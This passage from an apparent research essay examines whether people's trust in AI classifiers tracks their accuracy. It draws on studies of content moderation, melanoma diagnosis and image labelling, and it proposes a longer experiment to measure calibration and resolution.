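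Equal averages can also hide opposite reactions. If highlighting had raised trust by 0.3 points for half the users and lowered it by 0.3 for the rest, the average would have stayed the same, but the standard deviation would have risen from 0.55 to about 0.62. The standard deviations with highlighting were lower, at 0.43 and 0.40, which counts against that possibility. Highlighting could still have reassured the most suspicious users and put off the most trusting, which would have narrowed the spread around the same average. Each participant rated only one version of the tool, once, so the data can't show whether this happened.

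### People whose trust doesn't follow performance

Researchers who ask for trust ratings after every task can see how each person's trust changes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes a model that treats trust in a robot as a running tally of its successes and failures:

trust = (α + w × successes) / (α + β + w × successes + v × failures)

Here α and β represent the person's initial opinion, and w and v are the weights she gives each success and each failure. As the tally grows, each new result changes her trust less.

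Most participants' ratings fitted this model well, and the paper calls these people Bayesian decision makers. A second type, whom later papers call oscillators, gave ratings that swung up and down in ways the model didn't predict. A third type, the disbelievers, reported low trust throughout.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted 130 people the same way and found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. All three types appeared at every level of reliability, so the disbelievers weren't just the people given the worst system.

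A disbeliever gives a tool with 3% accuracy the low trust it deserves, but would trust a good tool about as little. If disbelievers were equally common among the 98 users of Papenmeier's bad classifier, there were about 19 of them. An experiment in which each person sees only one tool can't show which users were disbelievers and which had noticed its errors.

Disbelievers may already distrust automation before they use the system. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), they had significantly lower expectations of automation than the other two types. They were also less extroverted than the oscillators, though the analysis covered only 45 people.

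These types are partly a product of the method. The researchers grouped people by how low their ratings were and how far those ratings strayed from the model. They used k-means clustering, which produces as many groups as the researcher asks for. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, instead used five patterns to describe how users' trust and their confidence in their own ability changed.

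A person can also fit the model perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If each failure counts twice as much as each success, her trust in a tool with 76% accuracy will settle at 0.76 / (0.76 + 2 × 0.24), or about 61%, though she would still rank tools correctly by accuracy.

### The right order is not enough

Without highlighting, trust scores rise from 2.0 at 3% accuracy to 2.6 at 76% and 3.0 at 97%. Trust increases by about 0.08 points for every ten percentage points of accuracy between the first two scores and by 0.17 between the last two, but given the size of the groups, the scores are also compatible with a straight line.

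No one knows how trust changes between 3% and 76% accuracy. It might climb steadily, in which case a tool with 65% accuracy would score about 2.5. Or it might stay at 2.0 until accuracy reaches 70% and then jump, in which case people would trust the 65% tool no more than one that is almost always wrong. Papenmeier acknowledges in the thesis that three classifiers can't show whether trust is proportional to accuracy.

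Testing more classifiers would add points to the curve but would not show whether trust was calibrated, because trust scores do not naturally correspond to levels of accuracy. The next table converts the scores to percentages in two ways, first using the full range of possible scores and then only the range possible for someone who answers the general questions neutrally.

| Classifier's accuracy | Mean trust | Percentage of full range | Percentage of practical range |
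|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.02 | 32% | 22% |
| 76% | 2.63 | 47% | 46% |
| 97% | 3.00 | 56% | 60% |

Both conversions suggest that people trusted the bad classifier too much and the other two too little, but there is no reason to accept either, because agreeing that a system "works reliably" doesn't commit anyone to a percentage. Any conversion that gives higher percentages to higher scores preserves the order of the three classifiers, but people who trusted an excellent tool only slightly more than a terrible one would also have ranked the classifiers correctly.

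The order also depended on the highlighting. With faithful highlighting, trust averaged 2.68 for the best classifier and 2.63 for the middle one, although their accuracy differed by 21 percentage points. Without highlighting, the gap in trust was 0.37 points. The evidence that faithful highlighting shrank this gap is borderline (p is about 0.055, calculated from the published averages). In the thesis, trust in the middle classifier with random highlighting was also not significantly higher than trust in the bad classifier with no highlighting.

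Highlighting therefore seems to have mattered least for the bad classifier, whose errors were obvious. A moderator choosing between a good classifier and a mediocre one has less evidence to judge by, and highlighting may have made the difference harder to see.

### Asking for percentages

Researchers can avoid the conversion problem by asking people how often they think a system is right. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), with 418 British adults and a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. Participants saw 15 skin lesions, each with the classifier's melanoma score, a saliency map, and a reliability score showing how closely the image resembled the classifier's training data.

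For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, each from 0 to 100. The tenth of participants with the most accurate estimates earned a £1.50 bonus. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the classifier's actual performance. They used six benchmarks for that performance, including the classifier's accuracy on the cases that person had seen.

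They also varied the introduction. One group saw no example predictions. Three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

Only the disclosure of this limitation reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases. People who learned of it differed from those who saw no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. A general trust questionnaire at the end showed no difference once the researchers allowed for characteristics such as people's propensity to trust AI.

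The disclosure raised trust. Average ratings were about 67 out of 100 in the group without examples and 73 in the group that learned of the limitation. The disclosure apparently didn't make people more cautious, so where it improved calibration, it may have done so by raising trust that had been too low.

Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve with experience but found no evidence that it did. This result is weak because they could not get reliable estimates from the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, so those who couldn't recognise melanoma had little to learn from the 15 predictions.

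The cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. The researchers had divided the lesions into five sets, and which set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, compared with about 3% for the introductions. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were.

Much of that 31% could appear even if nobody had noticed any difference in the classifier's quality. Suppose everyone gives a rating of 70, and the classifier is right on 60% of one set and 90% of another. The ratings miss by 10 points for the first set and 20 for the second, so the set explains all the variation in calibration even though everyone gave the same rating. The ratings themselves are better evidence. The sets explained about 6% of the variation in ratings, which suggests that people noticed differences in quality,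 but not strongly.

Participants also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Their ratings of the three correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. If people give nearly the same answer to all three questions, researchers may as well ask about accuracy, because they can compare that answer with the classifier's actual accuracy.

### The right amount of trust in the wrong labels

The main analyses averaged each person's ratings over all 15 lesions, so they measure calibration but not resolution, and don't show whether people gave lower ratings to the wrong predictions.

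Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, provide data on both. They showed 74 people, mostly students, 160 photographs with labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that later systems have far surpassed. They chose the photographs so that half the labels were wrong, and they cropped and blurred half the images. After each label, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100, then either kept the label or replaced it.

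| Label | Image | Average trust | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Clear | 72 | 87% |
| Right | Unclear | 51 | 60% |
| Wrong | Unclear | 36 | 31% |
| Wrong | Clear | 24 | 7% |

Trust averaged 46 out of 100 for a classifier that was right half the time. People kept 47% of the labels on clear images and 46% on unclear ones. By these overall figures, they were about equally well calibrated on both kinds of image.

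Their resolution was very different. The measure of discrimination, d′, was about 2.6 for clear images and 0.7 for unclear ones. People kept a wrong label on an unclear image almost five times as often as on a clear one, and they made up for it in the totals by rejecting more right labels. (The unclear images with wrong labels were also less familiar to participants than those with right labels, so part of the remaining discrimination may reflect the pictures themselves.)

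A moderator whose overall trust is right can therefore still accept the wrong labels. With the 3% tool this problem is almost invisible.

### Saying and doing

Ingram and colleagues told participants that the trust rating should reflect their whole experience with the classifier, not just the latest label. The images came in random order, so such a rating should have changed only a little from one image to the next. Yet trust averaged 72 after correct labels on clear images and 24 after wrong ones. Participants seem to have mostly rated the latest label.

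People's trust ratings didn't always match what they did with a label. When the classifier called a rowboat a speedboat, people tended to replace the label, but their trust stayed relatively high. They may have thought the mistake was reasonable.

Differences between people support the same conclusion. Those with a stronger general tendency to trust machines reported slightly more trust after wrong labels (correlations of 0.09 for clear images and 0.12 for unclear ones). But they were no more likely to overrely on the classifier by keeping those labels.

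In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, the correlation between average trust and the rate of switching to wrong labels is only about 0.3 across all nine groups. That figure is rough because the best classifier made so few errors that its switching rates depend on a few people. The comparison between the other two classifiers is more reliable. Without highlighting, people trusted the middle classifier 0.6 points more than the bad one, but they switched to wrong labels at nearly the same rate, 11% for the middle classifier and 9% for the bad one.

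In other experiments, trust and behaviour changed together. Yin and colleagues measured how often people switched to a model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. Rechkemmer and Yin did the same, and found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected both measures more than its confidence scores did.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hearing that a model is good can raise everyone's trust in it and reliance on it, even if the people who report the most trust are not the ones who follow it most. Average trust may therefore predict which of two tools people will follow more, but one person's low trust score is a much poorer guide to whether she will reject a particular wrong label.

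### An experiment that would test the claim

A longer version of Papenmeier's experiment could test whether trust is calibrated. Each participant would use five tools in random order, with accuracies of 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%, and would see 40 posts with each. The total of 200 posts is somewhat more than the 160 images in Ingram's study. The researchers could fix the number of errors each tool makes, so that a 60% tool didn't look like a 75% one by chance.

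After using each tool, participants would estimate what percentage of its labels were right and fill in the trust questionnaire for comparison with earlier work. The researchers would then fit a line for each person, plotting her estimates against the tools' true accuracy. A well-calibrated person's estimates would match the true accuracy, giving a line with a slope of 1, while a disbeliever's line would be low and flat. If a person's estimates typically strayed from her own line by 15 percentage points, the standard error of her slope would be about 0.3. That is precise enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0 for most individuals, but not from a slope of 0.7.

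People who use several tools can compare them, which most moderators can't do. The researchers should therefore also separately analyse the data from the first tool each person used. That tool would have faithful highlighting for some participants, random highlighting for others and none for the rest. If explanations don't distort trust, the three groups should trust equally accurate tools to the same degree.

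Another group would label the posts twice without any tool, to show how many answers people change anyway.

Participants would earn money for each correct label and could switch the tool off at any time. When they switched it off would show how bad a tool has to be before each person gives up on it, and how many posts it takes them to do so.

The intermediate accuracies would also make resolution measurable. Papenmeier's participants labeled 79% of posts correctly on their own. In a set of 40 posts, a person with that accuracy would see about five that the 60% tool got right and she got wrong, and about 13 that it got wrong and she got right. With the 3% tool, she would almost never see a post that the tool got right and she got wrong.
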